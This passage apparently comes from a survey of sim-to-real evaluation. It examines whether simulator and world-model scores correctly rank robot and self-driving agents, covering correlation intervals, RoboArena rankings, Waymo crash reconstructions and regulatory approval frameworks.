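Badithela and colleagues left out a seventh model, with a real score of 0.051, when they calculated the 0.05. An invented example shows how much such a model can affect the correlation. Suppose a simulator gives their other six models scores of 0.40, 0.44, 0.42, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.42, in order from best to worst in reality. The correlation with the real scores is 0.01, so the simulator is useless for choosing among them. Adding the seventh model with a simulated score of 0.05 raises the correlation to 0.96.

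The three weakest planners similarly raised the correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Conversely, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that when agents perform about equally well, small random differences can change the coefficient a lot. Studies should report how much the agents differ in performance and recalculate the correlation without the weakest ones.

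The number of agents matters too. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n agents comes from converting it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. The table applies this to the published results. For SIMPLER and PolaRiS, whose correlations are averages over tasks or scenes, the interval is the one that a single task with that correlation would have.

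| Study | Agents | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, success, sliding on | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Kadian and colleagues, success, sliding off | 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues (SIMPLER) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Jain and colleagues (PolaRiS) | 4 | 0.90 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| Yang and colleagues (RoboLab) | 4 | 0.68 | −0.81 to 0.99 |
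| Jeon and colleagues (RoboWorld) | 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Badithela and colleagues, weakest model left out | 6 | 0.05 | −0.79 to 0.83 |

Only RoboWorld's interval is narrow, and the formula is unreliable if one or two extreme agents produce most of the correlation. The 0.05 is also very uncertain. RoboLab ranked its four models in the same order as RoboArena, which is better than its Pearson correlation suggests, but a random order of four models would match one time in 24. PolaRiS has more support than its interval implies, because its correlation was high in all six scenes. However, all six scenes used the same four models, so they give little evidence about how a fifth would rank, and running those four more often would not add any.

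The real order may itself be uncertain. Badithela and colleagues developed a test that keeps the chance of getting any pair wrong below 10%. After 5,106 real runs of the seven models, it could place one model last and one second to last, but it could not separate the top five. RoboArena's leaderboard formula produces a complete order, but that order changed as results came in. Between 2,450 and 5,106 runs, the fifth-placed model rose to fourth, and second and third place swapped. A simulator that reproduced the leaderboard's exact order on a given day would therefore be reproducing some differences that are due to chance.

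AnyRank can also use simulated scores to choose which real runs to do first, without letting a bad simulator corrupt the result, but this saves few runs. In a towel-folding test with a world model whose scores correlated at 0.89 with real results, the order was settled after 195 real runs, compared with 204 without simulation. Simulation is good at identifying the clearly weaker agents, but a few real runs are enough to identify them too.

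### Cars have hardly been tested this way

No driving study described here has run a whole set of competing planners through a simulator and then through comparable tests on public roads. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real junctions, explains why its team did not try. Real traffic is hard to repeat, the team would have had to get the software working in real time on a car with different sensors and controls, and staging the traffic could endanger other people.

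Yang and colleagues list several papers on driving software that report tests on real vehicles. The papers' results can't simply be combined to show whether a simulated order holds in the real world, because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures all differ.

Each of the studies that include real driving lacks something that a ranking needs. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events such as stops and junctions from road tests of one driving agent, replayed two seconds of each recording, and let the agent drive the next eight in simulation. The simulated and real results were highly correlated on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. This is good evidence that the simulator can predict how this agent behaves from one event to the next, but not that it would rank agents in the right order, because the simulator's error might be different for a second agent.

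*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three versions of the steering software in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The version trained only on recordings had the smallest error on recorded drives, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, but failed when steering in simulation. The other two worked on the road, where the team collected data from 500 users over about two months. The road results don't include the version that failed in simulation, so they can't confirm that it was the worst. Also, how much people use a system is only loosely related to how safely it drives.

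*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several agents in the real world, on a converted radio-controlled car. It tested whether scores on recorded data predict driving performance, both in the CARLA simulator and on the car. The car needed simpler networks, so the two sets of agents differed.

A proper comparison would be expensive but feasible if testers counted interventions by safety drivers instead of deaths. If one agent needed an intervention every 100 kilometres and another every 150, each would have to drive about 12,000 kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a test fleet could do that for eight agents, but few universities could. Until someone does, the robot studies are the best available guide, but they involve slow movements, few moving obstacles and no other drivers.

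### What companies do before release

Companies use simulation more to check one system than to rank several. In a Waymo study, for example, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

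The choice of crashes favours the software, because human drivers failed in every one of them. The reconstructions can show that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people, but they include none of the situations that people handle easily and software might not.

Waymo's researchers later added a stricter and fairer comparison than the people who had crashed, a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. In the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake, this model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. The 2021 study had fewer than 40 cases of this kind, so the difference is at most five crashes. Waymo also chose the town, built the reconstructions and designed the human model.

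More recently, Waymo (2026) described a world model that generates rare scenes so that the company can test its software on them before they occur on the road. These scenes widen the range of the test, but they don't show that software that does better in them also does better in the real versions. That is hard to check because the real events are rare.

The British company Wayve uses a world model called GAIA-3 in a similar way. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that early studies found its simulated tests closely matched real driving results, and that it now rejects a fifth as many artificial tests as before. Comparing this with the robot studies would require knowing how many versions of the software Wayve tested and how much they differed. EVMagz reports that Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government.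 The project is meant to establish whether world models like GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation, which suggests that its participants consider the question open.

### What approval schemes ask

Unlike a developer choosing among five candidate versions, a regulator must decide whether to allow one system on public roads.

A UN working party has proposed a way to do this, which de Gelder and colleagues describe as having several pillars. Simulation covers many situations cheaply, track tests repeat a few of them with a real car, and road tests expose the car to unplanned traffic. The framework also includes an audit of how the developer manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in use. By 2024 there were UN rules for automated lane keeping and EU rules for four uses of automated vehicles.

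The UN guidelines and the EU's regulation of 2022 also require evidence that the simulator itself is credible. A developer has to show what the simulator is for, where it stops being valid and how its results compare with physical tests. ISO 34502, an international standard from the same year, describes how to organise a safety evaluation around scenarios.

The evidence supporting a simulator comes from testing one agent on many events in both simulation and the real world, as in *Sim2Val*. To support a ranking, a developer needs results from many agents in both settings, like those Kadian and colleagues collected. A developer can have either kind of evidence without the other.

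Suppose agent A causes two injuries per million kilometres and agent B causes four, and the regulator's limit is 1.5. A simulator that finds only a quarter of the injuries would give them rates of 0.5 and 1. It would correctly rank A first, but both agents would pass when neither should. With a better simulator, one that is always within 10% of the true rate, a developer could show that an agent with a true rate of 1 is below the limit. But if a new version of that agent had a true rate of 0.95, the same simulator could easily rank it behind the old one.
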